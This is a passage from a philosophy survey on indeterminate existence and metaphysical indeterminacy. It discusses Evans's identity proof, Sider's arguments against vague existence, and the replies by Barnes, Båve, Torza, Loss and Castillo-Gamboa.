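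Philosophers also disagree about whether quantum mechanics involves any metaphysical indeterminacy. *Unexpected Quantum Indeterminacy* (2024) quotes Skow's observation that several interpretations make no use of it. One is Bohmian mechanics, on which particles always have exact positions. Skow also mentions the many interpretations descended from Hugh Everett's, on which all possible outcomes of a measurement occur. However, Wilson and Calosi (2021) argue in *Metaphysical Indeterminacy in the Multiverse* that a popular version of Everett's approach does contain indeterminacy.

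*Multi-field as a Determinable* (2025) rejects the use of precisifications for quantum cases on other grounds. In a superposition, a system's state combines several alternatives, each with a numerical weight, and experiments show these alternatives interfering with one another. If exactly one alternative obtains and it is unsettled which, it is hard to see what it could interfere with. The paper also objects that the approach seems to reduce indeterminacy to ignorance. Barnes and Williams would deny this, since they hold that there is no settled fact to be ignorant of. But that reply does not solve the interference problem, and the paper uses determinables instead.

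None of this shows that complete worlds are unsuitable for the chair, since no theorem rules out a complete world that contains a chair, or one that contains only the pieces. If the objection succeeds, Barnes and Williams's theory doesn't cover all metaphysical indeterminacy, but it may still be right about indeterminate composition.

### Partial situations

Darby and colleagues replace complete worlds with situations, which are parts of worlds and leave many questions open. For example, the situation consisting of the Second World War contains no information about the First.

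For the electron, they use four situations. The spin in one direction is up in the first situation and down in the second, and in both, nothing is true or false about the spin in a second direction. The spin in the second direction is up in the third situation and down in the fourth, and in both, nothing is true or false about the spin in the first direction. No situation assigns values in both directions, so none conflicts with the theory. All four are parts of the actual world.

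Darby and colleagues avoid making the world contradictory by denying that everything true in a part is true in the whole. For example, "All the students passed" may be true in a situation containing one class and false in a larger one containing the whole region. On their rule, a claim that is true in one part is also true in the whole unless it conflicts with a truth in another part. If two parts conflict over a claim, it is indeterminate in the whole. Excluded middle still holds, because "the spin is up or it isn't" is true in the first two situations and conflicts with nothing in the others. But neither side of the disjunction is true in the world as a whole, so bivalence fails.

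Darby and colleagues apply the same method to a claim about existence in fiction. They think there is no fact about whether the monster in the film *The Babadook* is real or only represents a mother's grief. They combine a situation that contains a monster with one that doesn't. In the combined situation, it is indeterminate whether there is a monster, but determinate that there either is or isn't one.

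We can treat the half-built chair the same way, with one situation in which the pieces compose something and another in which they compose nothing. But here it is much harder to believe that what is true in a situation can fail to be true in a larger one. "All the students passed" can become false when a larger situation contains more students, but "There is a chair" doesn't seem to work like that. If part of the actual world contains a chair, then surely the actual world does too. Darby and colleagues can insist on their rule, but then they have to explain how a thing can be in a part of the world without being in the world. For spin, they only had to say that an electron's property depends on which part we consider.

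### Vagueness in the world that comes from words

So far, calling indeterminacy "worldly" has meant both that it is in the world and that our words don't produce it. In *Quantifier Variance, Vague Existence, and Metaphysical Vagueness*, Sud separates the positive claim that there is vagueness in the world, in the sense that it is indefinite whether some state of affairs obtains, from the negative claim that some vagueness is not due to our representations. He argues that a view called quantifier variance implies the positive claim but not the negative one.

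Eli Hirsch, who defends quantifier variance, holds that many languages could have expressions like our "there is" that follow different rules of composition, and that none of these expressions describes reality better than the others. One tribe might say that a tabletop and a base compose something when they are stuck together to a degree above 0.43, while another might require a degree above 0.44. If a top and base are stuck together to degree 0.435, "Something is composed of them" is true in the first tribe's language and false in the second's. English speakers have never chosen between such rules, so the sentence is indefinite in English. This view explains indefinite existence in terms of language, much as one would explain the vagueness of "tall".

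To show that this still puts vagueness in the world, Sud imagines a long row of tabletop and base pairs, each a mile from the next and stuck together slightly more firmly than the one before. By classical logic, there is a last pair that composes nothing, and the next pair composes a table. But such a small difference in firmness can't separate composing nothing from *definitely* composing something, so that next pair composes a table, though not definitely. Its table couldn't be made of another pair's parts, which are at least a mile away, so the table itself exists, but not definitely.

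This is the *de re* claim, which van Inwagen and Korman avoided, that there is something whose existence is indefinite. Sud thinks philosophers reject it because of a slip in reasoning. We can never properly say of a particular table that its existence is indefinite, because that would have to be definitely so, and nothing *definitely* exists indefinitely. It doesn't follow that there is no such table, just as someone in a row of men may be tall but not definitely tall, even though we can't say who. Torza (2017), in *Vague Existence*, prefers to say that existence can't be vague but can be "super-vague", meaning vague at every higher order.

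The rest of Sud's argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose there is no vagueness in the world, so that whatever property a thing has, it definitely has.
2. Everything has some property.
3. So everything definitely has some property.
4. Definitely, anything that has a property exists.
5. So everything definitely exists.

But one of the tables doesn't definitely exist, so the supposition is false. The fourth step is the most open to dispute, since someone might say that a thing can have properties on a precisification where it doesn't exist. Sud replies that if a thing could have a property without existing, it could also belong to a set without existing. A second set that left out only that thing would have the same existing members as the first, so the two would be the same set, and the thing would both belong to it and not belong to it. He also admits that a follower of Hirsch might deny that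 this kind of indefiniteness concerns states of affairs, though he thinks the resulting logic would be awkward.

If the argument works, someone who traces all indefiniteness to language can still accept that what exists is unsettled. Hirsch's view would then allow indefinite existence without metaphysical indeterminacy as Barnes and Williams define it. But which tables exist would also seem to depend partly on how people speak. Sud notes that some will, understandably, see this as a reason to reject quantifier variance.

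### Are chairs like electrons?

Eklund's distinction between vagueness and indeterminacy suggests that the chair and the electron may not be examples of the same phenomenon. In *Metaphysical Vagueness and Metaphysical Indeterminacy* he favours a hybrid view, on which physics or the future may well be metaphysically indeterminate, while the vagueness behind puzzles about gradual series comes from language. He doesn't argue for the view there, but he describes two differences that make it attractive.

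Suppose we define "nice" by saying only that numbers below 13 are nice and numbers above 15 are not. It is then indeterminate whether 14 is nice, and nobody minds the sharp line between 12, which is determinately nice, and 13, which is not. In a row of men, however, a sharp line between the determinately tall and the borderline cases is almost as hard to believe in as one between the tall and everyone else. The chair series is like the row of men, while an electron with no settled spin seems more like the number 14.

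The other difference is that vagueness has what Eklund calls a "bottom-up" character. We can trace any puzzle about a gradual series to one expression, such as "tall" or "few". By contrast, it may be indeterminate whether an electron passed through one slit or another without this being due to the electron or to either slit.

This is awkward for indeterminate existence, which seems to belong on both sides. The blocks drift together gradually, so this should be a case of vagueness. But van Inwagen designed the sentence "there is something larger than either block" so that its indeterminacy would not come from any word in it. Anyone who accepts the example must either deny that vagueness always comes from one expression or say that here it comes from "there is". Van Inwagen takes the first option, while Barnes and Hirsch, for very different reasons, can take the second.

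### The theories compared

The table shows how each theory treats things that are borderline joined. The entries for Wilson, Akiba and partial situations apply those theories to a case they were not mainly designed for.

| Theory | Source of the indeterminacy | Logic | Indeterminate existence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Inwagen | Conditions for composition that have borderline cases | Three values; excluded middle fails | Yes |
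| Barnes and Williams | Unsettledness about which complete world is actualized | Classical | Yes, if domains vary between worlds |
| Wilson | A determinable without exactly one determinate | Classical | No; it allows blurred objects that definitely exist |
| Smith | Degrees of truth and existence | Many values; on the usual rules excluded middle is not always fully true | Yes, if existing to a degree counts as indeterminate |
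| Akiba | Variation along an extra dimension of reality | Classical at each point | Only if "there is" does not range over all points |
| Darby and colleagues | Conflict between partial situations | Excluded middle holds; bivalence fails | Yes, if "there is" claims can fail to carry over to the whole world |
| Hirsch, as Sud interprets him | Undecided meaning of "there is" | Classical | Yes, but language explains it |

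## Do the arguments of Evans and Sider rule out indeterminate existence?

Most of the theories just compared allow existence to be indeterminate, at least conditionally, and they would be mistaken if indeterminate existence were incoherent. Two arguments are meant to show that it is. Gareth Evans argued in 1978 that identity cannot be indeterminate in the world itself, and indeterminate existence seems to imply indeterminate identity. Sider argued more directly that "there is", used without restriction, cannot have more than one precisification.

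### Evans's proof

Evans's paper, *Can There Be Vague Objects?*, fills a single page. Williams (2006), in *Multiple actualities and ontically vague identity*, sets out the proof in five lines:

1. It is indeterminate whether *a* is identical to *b*.
2. So *a* has the property of being indeterminately identical to *b*.
3. It is not indeterminate whether *b* is identical to *b*.
4. So *b* does not have the property of being indeterminately identical to *b*.
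5. So *a* is not identical to *b*.

Line 1 is the supposition that Evans wants to refute, and line 3 is hard to deny, since everything is determinately itself. Lines 2 and 4 restate lines 1 and 3 as claims about the properties of *a* and *b*. Line 5 follows by Leibniz's law, the principle that identical things share all their properties.

Williams thinks the strongest form of the proof does not need the word "property", so it avoids the objection that being indeterminately identical to *b* is not a real property in the way that charge is. *a* is among the things that are indeterminately identical to *b*, but *b* is not. If *a* were *b*, then *b* would be among those things too.

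The conclusion that *a* is not *b* does not by itself contradict line 1. On the Barnes and Williams theory, for instance, a claim can be false while it is indeterminate whether it is true. In a clear borderline case, however, line 1 is itself determinate. Line 3 is also determinate, so if the steps are valid, it is determinate that *a* is not *b*, which contradicts line 1. Williams adds that the defender of indeterminate identity would be in trouble even without the contradiction, because every supposed case would turn out to involve two distinct things.

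### From existence to identity

Adapting an argument of Hawley's about sets, Williams argues that someone who believes only that it can be unsettled whether a chair exists cannot ignore a proof about identity. Suppose it is indeterminate whether an object A exists, where A is not a set. Consider the set of all things that are not sets, and the set of all such things other than A. Sets with the same members are identical, so these are two sets if A exists and one if it does not. It is therefore indeterminate whether they are identical.

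Van Inwagen's two blocks give a simpler case. Let T be the set containing only the two blocks, and let S be the set of all material things in their world, again counting only the blocks and anything they compose. T and S are the same set if the blocks have no fusion, but S has a third member if they do. While the blocks are in borderline contact, it is indeterminate whether T is S. If Evans's proof works, T is not S, so the blocks have a fusion. The same reasoning would apply to any borderline case of composition, so things would compose something whenever it was indeterminate whether they did. Either the proof fails or there are no such borderline cases.

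Williams also gives a version that uses fusions instead of sets, comparing the fusion of everything with the fusion of everything other than A. This version doesn't work for the blocks, because it assumes that any things have a fusion, which anyone who restricts composition denies. And if A is the fusion of the blocks, the fusion of everything other than A still includes both blocks, so leaving out A makes no difference.

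The version with sets needs only the standard axioms of set theory. Van Inwagen was willing to say that some of these sets might not exist, but Williams wants to keep the axioms, along with classical logic and Leibniz's law. He thinks a great deal depends on whether this is possible. Barnes argues that if it is indeterminate whether a thing has a property, it is often indeterminate whether there is a state of affairs of its having that property. So a successful proof against indeterminate identity would also count against indeterminate existence and, through it, against many other kinds of worldly indeterminacy.

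Some of these cases matter outside metaphysics. After a great psychological change, it may be unsettled whether the old man on trial is the person who committed the crime. If this were only a question of how we use the word "person", Williams finds it hard to see how anything ethically deep could depend on it.

### Several candidate worlds

The steps to lines 2 and 4 of Evans's proof can fail if "*a*" or "*b*" picks out different things on different precisifications. An inference about contingency fails for a similar reason. It is contingent that the number of planets is eight, since there could have been nine. But it does not follow that some number is contingently identical to eight, because the number eight could not have been any other number. The inference fails because "the number of planets" picks out different numbers in different possible situations.

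Philosophers already knew that an identity statement can be indeterminate when speakers have left a name's meaning open. Suppose nobody has decided which of many slightly different masses of rock "Kilimanjaro" names, and call one of them K1. It is indeterminate whether Kilimanjaro is K1, but no object is indeterminately identical to K1. Evans could accept this, because he argued against indeterminacy in the world, and here only language is unsettled.

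Williams argues that the world can also leave reference unsettled. What a word refers to depends partly on what speakers do and partly on what exists for them to refer to. Macbeth does everything a speaker should when he says "that dagger", but he refers to nothing, because there is no dagger in front of him. Similarly, speakers might do everything required to name one thing, while the world leaves unsettled which thing they have named.

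In Williams's example, an amoeba called Sue divides in two. We call the amoeba that then heads west Sally and the one that heads east Sandy. Suppose Sue survives, but it is unsettled which of the two she is. There are then two candidates for the actualized world. In one, Sue heads west and a new amoeba heads east, and in the other the directions are reversed. Since "Sandy" names whichever amoeba heads east, it names the new amoeba in the first world and Sue in the second. It is therefore indeterminate whether Sue is Sandy. This indeterminacy comes from Sue's unsettled location, since we gave the name in the ordinary way, by pointing.

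The proof fails at the step from line 3 to line 4 when *a* is Sue and *b* is Sandy. Line 3 is true, because Sandy is Sandy in both worlds. But each of the two amoebas is Sandy in one world and not in the other, so each is indeterminately identical to Sandy. Sandy therefore has this property, whichever amoeba she is. According to line 4 she lacks it, so line 4 is false.

The proof about the blocks fails at the same step if we take T as *a* and S as *b*. "The set of all the material things" picks out a set with two members in one admissible world and a set with three in the other. In the world with two things, S is T, and T is S in one world but not in the other. So S is indeterminately identical to S there, contrary to line 4, and the proof doesn't establish that the blocks have a fusion.

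This reply concedes something to Evans. Williams defends the claim that an identity *statement* can be indeterminate because of how the world is, but not the stronger claim that two given objects can stand in the identity relation indeterminately. Anyone who accepts the stronger claim, as van Inwagen does, needs another reply, and van Inwagen's is to reject some of the inferences that Williams keeps. But the half-built chair requires only the weaker claim. Since Evans wanted to show that worldly indeterminacy leads to contradiction, a consistent description of one case of it is enough to answer him, even if someone doubts that any real amoeba is like Sue.

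### Sider's two principles

Sider's argument in *Against Vague Existence* (2003) concerns the words "there is". He assumes that a vague expression must have several precisifications, and he compares "there is" with an ordinary vague word, "bald". We can describe the precisifications of "bald" using sets of people, such as the set of those with fewer than 100 hairs on their heads. We have to say "there is such a set", but this causes no trouble, because the existence of the sets is not in question.

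If "there is" is itself vague, we have no precise vocabulary for describing its precisifications. Let ∃₁ and ∃₂ be two precisifications of "there is", and suppose that "Something is composed of the two blocks" is true on ∃₁ and false on ∃₂. The natural explanation is that ∃₁ and ∃₂ have different domains, because there is an object composed of the blocks that ∃₁ ranges over and ∃₂ does not. But this explanation entails that there is an object composed of the blocks. Sider (2009), in *Against Vague and Unnatural Existence*, adds that we can assert the explanation only if it is determinately true. If it is, then it is also determinately true that the blocks compose something, so the case is not borderline.

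Sider had given an earlier version of the argument in 2001, and Castillo-Gamboa isolates the two principles on which it relies:

- **Domains:** if "there is" has two different precisifications, then something is in the domain of one and not in the domain of the other.
- **Unrestricted:** everything is in the domain of every precisification of "there is".

If "there is" had two precisifications, Domains would imply that something is missing from one of their domains, while Unrestricted implies that nothing is missing from either. So "there is" does not have two precisifications. Unrestricted seems to follow from the way philosophers use "there is" in this debate. Someone who says "There is no beer" usually means that there is none in the house, and it may be vague what counts as being in the house. But someone who asks whether the blocks have a fusion intends to speak about everything, without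 restriction.

The argument doesn't by itself show that existence is always determinate, since Korman allows indeterminate existence without a second precisification of "there is". Defenders of vague quantification have also questioned the argument's principles. *Imprecise Quantification* (2019) considers two natural reconstructions of the argument and concludes that each can be resisted.

### Barnes's reply

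In *Metaphysically indeterminate existence*, Barnes denies that we can rely on Domains. As before, suppose that *a* determinately exists and that it is indeterminate whether *b* does. ∃₁ is meant to have the domain {*a*, *b*} and ∃₂ the domain {*a*}. But a domain can contain only things that exist, so if *b* does not exist, neither does {*a*, *b*}. It is therefore indeterminate whether ∃₁ has a domain at all.

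It is also indeterminate whether the two domains differ, because they can differ only if there are two of them. Barnes therefore does not have to assert the opening claim of Sider's explanation, that "there is an object that ∃₁ ranges over and ∃₂ does not". She can say that it is indeterminate whether ∃₁ has a domain, and that if it has one, that domain leaves nothing out.

This is why Barnes states the case *de dicto*. It is indeterminate even whether the name "*b*" refers to anything. She agrees that Sider's conclusion would be unavoidable if we made the *de re* claim instead.

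But if we can't distinguish ∃₁ from ∃₂ by what they range over, we need another way to tell them apart. Barnes holds that a theory of precisifications works only if the precisifications are determinately distinct, so she rejects the suggestion that there is a single quantifier and it is indeterminate whether its domain is {*a*} or {*a*, *b*}. She instead identifies a precisification by a description that fixes what the quantifier ranges over, or more exactly by a function from such descriptions to domains. For ∃₁, the description is roughly a command to take everything, even what exists only indeterminately. This command is determinately different from a command to take only what determinately exists, even though it is unsettled whether obeying the first would give us anything more than *a*.

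This resembles Williams's reply to Evans. The definite description "the set of all the material things" has a precise meaning, but the world leaves open which set it picks out. Likewise, we know exactly which command goes with ∃₁, but the world leaves open whether that command yields a domain.

Barnes uses a comparison with possibility to answer a possible objection that ∃₂ is bold too, since it takes *a* and, according to ∃₂, there is nothing else. If something exists at one possible world but not at another, it is still true at the second that there could have been such a thing, because of how things are at the first. Similarly, even from the standpoint of ∃₂ it is indeterminate whether *b* exists, because ∃₁ represents *b* as existing. So recognizing nothing beyond *a* is not enough to make ∃₂ bold.

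Barnes admits that the bold command needs more careful wording, because "even what exists only indeterminately" sounds like the *de re* claim she wants to avoid. She suggests that an accurate version would probably have to be counterfactual, specifying what to include if there were such a thing as *b* without referring to *b* as though it were already there. Several descriptions may also yield the same domain. In that case, she says, either one is privileged, perhaps because it is simpler or more natural, or a precisification corresponds to a set of descriptions instead of a single one.

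None of this will help someone who doesn't understand what it would be for existence to be indeterminate, since the bold command uses that notion. But Sider supposes that "there is" has two precisifications and tries to derive a contradiction. Barnes is entitled to use the idea of indeterminate existence to show that the derivation fails, just as Sider uses it to start the derivation.

### Must the domains differ determinately?

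Castillo-Gamboa is not convinced by this reply. He says Barnes has shown at most that the domains of ∃₁ and ∃₂ do not *determinately* differ, but Domains is only the claim that they differ. If they do differ, then one of them leaves something out, and Sider's contradiction still seems to follow.

We can test the complaint by considering both ways the unsettled question might turn out. Barnes's remark about ∃₁ suggests reading Unrestricted as requiring that no precisification's domain leave anything out.

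| | If *b* exists | If *b* does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Domain of ∃₁ | {*a*, *b*} | none |
| Domain of ∃₂ | {*a*} | {*a*} |
| Something is in one domain and not in the other | true | false |
| No domain leaves anything out | false | true |

Exactly one of the two principles holds in each column. It is therefore determinate that they are not both true, although it is indeterminate which fails. Sider's argument needs both, so it has a false premise either way.

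The complaint is partly right. Barnes's reply does not show that the domains are the same, and they may differ. If they do, *b* exists and ∃₂ leaves it out, so Unrestricted is false. Barnes's reply is incomplete without some reason to think that a precisification of "there is" could leave out something that exists.

In an unpublished paper, *Vague Existence*, which Castillo-Gamboa reports, Jeffrey Russell argues that Unrestricted begs the question against indeterminate existence, just as a corresponding principle about "red" would beg the question against the vagueness of "red". On that principle, if a property is a precisification of "red", then every red thing has it. But in classical logic there is exactly one set of red things, and different precisifications of "red" apply to different sets, so they can't all apply to every red thing. If a rose is red but not *determinately* red, a precisification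 may be admissible even though it excludes the rose. The principle would therefore rule out all but the most inclusive precisifications, and nobody thinks that this shows "red" to be precise.

Sider could say that covering everything is part of what unrestricted quantification means, but applying to all red things is also part of what "red" means. In each case, we can reasonably demand only that a precisification not leave out anything that is determinately red, or that determinately exists. Barnes similarly observes that, from the standpoint of a precisification on which the rose is red, a precisification on which it is not red is too strict.

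The two replies therefore fit together, even though Castillo-Gamboa presents them as attacks on different principles and sympathizes only with Russell's. They also satisfy Sider's own standard for assertion, which is that we may assert only what is determinately true. By that standard, we may assert neither Domains nor Unrestricted about *a* and *b*, so we can't give an argument that uses both as premises.

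Kim (2022), in *To Be or Not to Be*, raises a different problem, about what it means for domains to vary. In Barnes's example, *a* determinately exists and one domain is bigger than the other, which Kim calls weak variation. Domains vary strongly when something in one satisfies a certain predicate and nothing in the other does. She argues that it can be indeterminate whether domains vary only if we mean strong variation, and that Barnes and Sider both imagine weak variation because they assume that something determinately exists.

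The domains need not differ in size. Barnes mentions a world in which it is determinate that there is exactly one thing but indeterminate which thing it is, so that one domain is {*a*} and the other is {*b*}. But in cases of composition, the domains differ both in size and in what satisfies a predicate. Van Inwagen's predicate "larger than either block" gives the kind of variation that Kim asks for, even though both blocks determinately exist. Barnes's reply applies to it without change, since it is indeterminate whether anything in either domain is larger than either block. Kim's distinction shows that the example with *a* and *b* has too little detail, because it does not specify what *b* would be like, but this does not seem to be a problem for indeterminate composition.

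### A reason to believe in metaphysical indeterminacy

Barnes suggests that indeterminate existence might be a reason to believe in metaphysical indeterminacy, though philosophers often treat it as a problem for that view. If metaphysical indeterminacy allows for indeterminate existence and semantic indeterminacy does not, then anyone convinced that existence can be indeterminate has to attribute the indeterminacy to the world rather than to language.

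The semantic theory has more trouble. If the world is perfectly settled and only our use of "there is" leaves a choice between ∃₁ and ∃₂, then it is settled whether *b* exists. If *b* exists, ∃₂ is just a restricted quantifier that excludes *b*, like "there is" used only for things in the house. If *b* does not exist, ∃₁ is not a genuine quantifier. Barnes calls such expressions pseudo-quantifiers, because they look like quantifiers but are meant to range over things that don't exist. We could introduce an expression "there is\*" and stipulate that "there is\* a unicorn" is true, but this would not give anyone a reason to believe in unicorns.

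On the semantic theory, one of the two candidates is determinately bad, and it is hard to see why our unrestricted "there is" should be indeterminate between them. On the metaphysical theory, it is not settled whether *b* exists, so it is not settled which candidate is bad. Neither candidate is determinately restricted or determinately a pseudo-quantifier.

This argument for metaphysical indeterminacy is only as strong as the case for indeterminate composition, since one can instead deny that existence is ever indeterminate. But someone persuaded by the example of the half-built chair can't easily attribute the indeterminacy to language alone. *Against 'Against 'Against Vague Existence''* (2018) similarly argues that the super-vague existence Torza defends cannot consistently be a kind of linguistic vagueness.

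### Making "there is" precise by stipulation

The semantic theorist can reply that candidate meanings need not be domains. Sider stressed that his argument shows at most that we can't think of the precisifications of "there is" as corresponding to different domains. In 2009 he considered an alternative, on which a precisification assigns to each sentence the meaning of some other sentence. Suppose *a* and *b* are now two pieces of wood attached to degree 0.8, a borderline degree of attachment. One precisification might treat "Something is composed of *a* and *b*" as meaning that they compose an object whose parts are all attached to one another to degree 0.9 or more, which is false. Another might treat it as meaning that *a* and *b* are attached to degree 0.7 or more, which is true.

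Sider objected that the second meaning is not a sharper version of the original. The original sentence says that there is an object of a certain kind, whereas the replacement mentions only the two pieces and how firmly they are attached.

In *How To Precisify Quantifiers*, Båve meets this objection by stipulating a new quantifier, "there is₁". It obeys the usual logical rules, which make it a quantifier, and the further principle that, for any₁ objects, there is₁ something they compose if and only if they are connected to degree *d* or higher. Different values of *d* give different precisifications. If *d* is 0.7, there is₁ something composed of *a* and *b*, and if *d* is 0.9, there is not₁. The sentence keeps the same form on every precisification, so Sider can't object that it is no longer about the existence of an object.

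Båve places two demands on such a definition. When we replace the vague word with the new one, every sentence that was borderline only because of that word must become definitely true or definitely false. Every sentence that already had a definite truth value must keep it. The second demand limits the choice of *d*, because if *d* is too high, some things that clearly exist will not exist₁, and if it is too low, things as far apart as Alpha Centauri and Båve's left thumb will have a fusion₁.

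Båve compares this with making "red" precise by stipulating that something is red₁ if and only if it reflects light in a certain exact way. Unlike that stipulation, his contains the new quantifier itself, so it does not define "there is₁" in other terms. But logicians also explain the ordinary quantifier partly by giving rules for its use, and he sees no reason why a stipulated rule should be any worse.

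Let "there is₇" be the quantifier with *d* = 0.7 and "there is₉" the one with *d* = 0.9. Then there is₇ something that "there is₉" leaves out, so one might object that "there is₉" is restricted. Båve replies that it is restricted only by the standard of the more tolerant quantifier. Requiring each precisification to be unrestricted by the standards of all the others would be unreasonable, because then there could be only one. In ordinary English, it is indeterminate whether "there is₉" leaves anything out, and also whether any two admissible precisifications have different domains. Båve reached this conclusion before Barnes published hers, although he was defending vagueness in the quantifier, not indeterminacy in the world.

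He also shows how to describe all these quantifiers at once. We can introduce a maximally tolerant quantifier, on which any objects have a fusion, and say that each of the others ranges over only those objects whose parts are connected to the required degree. Even someone who denies that a thumb and a star compose anything can understand and use the tolerant quantifier, because it doesn't have to mean the same as our ordinary "there is".

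### Does "there is" have a most natural meaning?

The tolerant quantifier seems better suited to describing the world than the quantifiers Båve uses it to describe, because it needs no arbitrary number like 0.7. If so, one may wonder why "there is" should mean any of the others in a serious inquiry into what exists.

This is close to Sider's second argument, which Båve does not try to answer. It relies on Lewis's idea that a word's meaning depends on how people use it and how natural the candidate meanings are. A natural meaning corresponds to a real division in the world. A word is vague when several candidates fit our use of it equally well and are equally natural. When one candidate fits well enough and is far more natural than its rivals, the word has that meaning and is not vague. This is why "electron" picks out electrons rather than an arbitrary collection of particles that fits what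 people have said about electrons so far. Sider holds that "there is" also has a uniquely natural meaning, and therefore has no precisifications.

His evidence is that we generally take the basic terms of our most successful theories to mark real divisions in the world, and that every successful theory uses quantifiers. Sider came to think that his objection to translations depended on the claim that quantifiers mark such a division. The objection rested on an intuition about which meanings are similar, and he had little confidence in that intuition. A defender of quantifier variance, such as Hirsch, can reply that the intuition merely reflects English grammar, since an equally good language could express the same meanings with sentences that begin "there exists". Sider accepts this reply if quantifier variance is true. He also allows that everyday English might use "there is" in a vague,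 less natural sense, but he thinks ontologists can choose to use the natural one.

The success of theories that use quantifiers is some reason to think that quantification matters to the structure of the world. It is a weaker reason to think that one exact rule of composition comes with it, because physicists can use "there is" successfully without deciding whether the pieces of a chair compose anything. Still, the naturalness argument is a serious challenge to Båve and Hirsch, because if "there is" has a uniquely natural meaning, that meaning does not leave open whether the cut-off is 0.7 or 0.9.

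Sider's argument has much less force against someone who thinks the world is the source of the indeterminacy. Even if "electron" has a uniquely natural meaning, it may be unsettled whether a certain region contains an electron, because the locations of electrons may themselves be indeterminate. Likewise, "there is" might have only one natural meaning, *everything without exception*, while it remains unsettled what everything includes. Barnes's precisifications would then represent different ways for the world to be, rather than different candidates for what English speakers mean. Van Inwagen goes further and denies that quantifiers are the sort of expression that could be vague or precise. Sider's first premise, that vagueness requires several candidate meanings, excludes both views from the start, and he acknowledged that it might not fit vagueness that is "in the world rather than in language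 or thought".

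## Can it be determinate that a case is borderline?

Barnes's and Russell's replies to Sider leave room for indeterminate existence, but its defenders must also be able to give examples of it. They usually cite a case like the half-built chair and say that it is indeterminate whether the pieces compose anything. If we may assert only what is determinately true, as Sider holds, they may say this only if the case is determinately borderline. Torza thinks that no such case can be determinately borderline, and that existence can be indeterminate only in a weaker way. Castillo-Gamboa argues that anyone who restricts composition is committed to determinately borderline cases, and that such cases are impossible.

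### Super-vague existence

Torza agrees with Sider that supposing "there is an F" to be vague leads to a contradiction when F is a precise predicate and "there is" is unrestricted. Anything that is F on one precisification would have to be in the domain and F on all of them, so the sentence would be true on all of them and therefore not vague.

But Torza uses the supervaluationist view of truth, on which a supposition that leads to a contradiction might be indeterminate instead of false. So unless the language in which Sider states his argument is itself precise, he cannot conclude that it is false that the sentence is vague. That language contains the phrase "there is a precisification on which", and Torza sees no reason to think that this phrase is precise. He compares it with "blue". We might say that the precisifications of "blue" correspond to the wavelengths from 450 to 490 nanometres,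 but 455 to 495 or 445 to 485 would do just as well. It is therefore vague which precisifications "blue" has, even though each one is exact.

Sider could give a second argument of the same form, this time against the supposition that it is *vague whether* the sentence is vague. Torza would make the same reply at the next level up, and so on without end. Let p be "there is an F", and let ∇ again mean "it is indeterminate whether". The dispute then concerns every claim in the series

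∇p, ∇∇p, ∇∇∇p, …

Existence is super-vague when none of these claims is true and none of them is false.

### Torza's model

To show that this is consistent, Torza constructs what he calls a negative supervaluationary semantics. Each point in a model represents a precisification and has its own domain. As in the earlier example with three worlds, different points can have different sets of admissible points, so what is indeterminate can vary from point to point. A claim is true in the model as a whole if it is true at every point.

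The semantics is "negative" because it makes every simple claim about an object false at points where the object doesn't exist. Torza considered letting such claims be true, but then the fusion of a mug and a table could take up space in his office even on a precisification where there are no composite objects.

His example of super-vague existence has two individuals, *a* and *b*, and an endless row of points. Individual *a* exists at every point, and *b* exists only at point 0. The points admissible from any point are that point and its immediate neighbours. Let p be "*b* exists". The table gives the truth values at the first five points.

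| Claim | Point 0 | Point 1 | Point 2 | Point 3 | Point 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | true | false | false | false | false |
| ∇p | true | true | false | false | false |
| ∇∇p | false | true | true | false | false |
| ∇∇∇p | true | true | true | true | false |

For example, ∇p is true at point 1 because points 0 and 2 are both admissible from there, and *b* exists at point 0 but not at point 2. ∇p is false at point 2 because *b* does not exist at points 1, 2 or 3. However many times we repeat ∇, the resulting claim is true at some point and false at all points far enough along the row, so it is neither true nor false in the model as a whole.

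Some familiar inferences fail on this semantics. Suppose it is super-vague whether there are any composite objects, and that Ted is composite if he exists. At points with composite objects, Ted exists and is not a simple. At the other points he doesn't exist, so "Ted is a simple" is false there as well. "Ted is not a simple" is therefore true in the model, but "something is not a simple" isn't. *Reductio ad absurdum* also fails, even for sentences that don't contain "determinately", whereas standard supervaluationism keeps it for those sentences.

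### Is super-vagueness a kind of vagueness?

Roberto Loss replies to Torza in *Against 'Against 'Against Vague Existence''*. He imagines that Ted and Alex both trace vagueness to language, and that Ted challenges Alex to produce two precisifications of "there is". They agree that one has the domain {*a*}. If Alex offers another with the domain {*a*, *b*}, he admits that *b* exists, so the first leaves something out. Alex then suggests that it is vague what precisifications there are. Ted asks for two precisifications of that claim, and Alex has the same problem. Alex can always move up a level, but he can't produce two precisifications at any level.

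If linguistic vagueness consists in having several precisifications, then nobody can consistently say that super-vagueness is linguistic vagueness. Loss concedes that Torza has found a gap in Sider's proof. But Sider concluded that existence is not vague, so a counterexample would have to be a case of vagueness.

Loss also objects that describing the model implies that both *a* and *b* exist, since they are its individuals. Torza could answer that *b* is only a stand-in, as van Inwagen's borderline objects were. This seems right about the mathematics, but it leaves open what *b* stands in for. If only our language is unsettled, it is settled whether there is a chair for *b* to represent.

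Loss thinks super-vagueness makes more sense if the indeterminacy is in the world. Suppose *b* exists in one of Barnes and Williams's admissible worlds but not in another. Barnes pointed out that it is then indeterminate whether the set {*a*, *b*} exists. Loss adds that it is also indeterminate whether there is a set that contains that set, and so on. So at every level it is indeterminate whether "there is" has two precisifications with different domains, because it is unsettled which world is actualized.

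But someone who accepts this explanation can now say that *b*'s existence is indeterminate. Barnes and Williams's worlds are abstract representations, and both exist whether or not *b* does. On the simplest version of their theory, it is true in each admissible world that it is indeterminate whether *b* exists. The case is therefore determinately borderline, which Castillo-Gamboa argues is impossible.

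### Two ways for existence to be vague

Castillo-Gamboa put his paper online in September 2023. PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, lists it as forthcoming in *Oxford Studies in Metaphysics*, but Volume 14 (2025) does not include it. There seems to be no published reply yet.

His argument uses the notion of a claim's being open, which means that its negation is not determinate. With D for "determinately" and O for "it is open that":

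Op ↔ ¬D¬p

It is indeterminate whether p when p and not-p are both open. A claim is open if it is true in at least one admissible world.

Castillo-Gamboa defines vague existence by analogy with contingent existence. There are two ways in which it can be contingent what exists. You exist but might not have existed, and Korman might have had a sister, although there is actually no such woman. Vague existence likewise has a positive and a negative form:

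- **Positive:** there is something such that it is open that it is nothing, or ∃x O¬∃y(y = x).
- **Negative:** it is open that there is something which actually is nothing, or O∃x @¬∃y(y = x), where @ means "actually".

The two blocks in borderline contact illustrate both. In the world with three things, existence is positively vague, because the fusion exists there but is missing from another admissible world. In the world with two things, existence is negatively vague, because another admissible world contains something that this one lacks.

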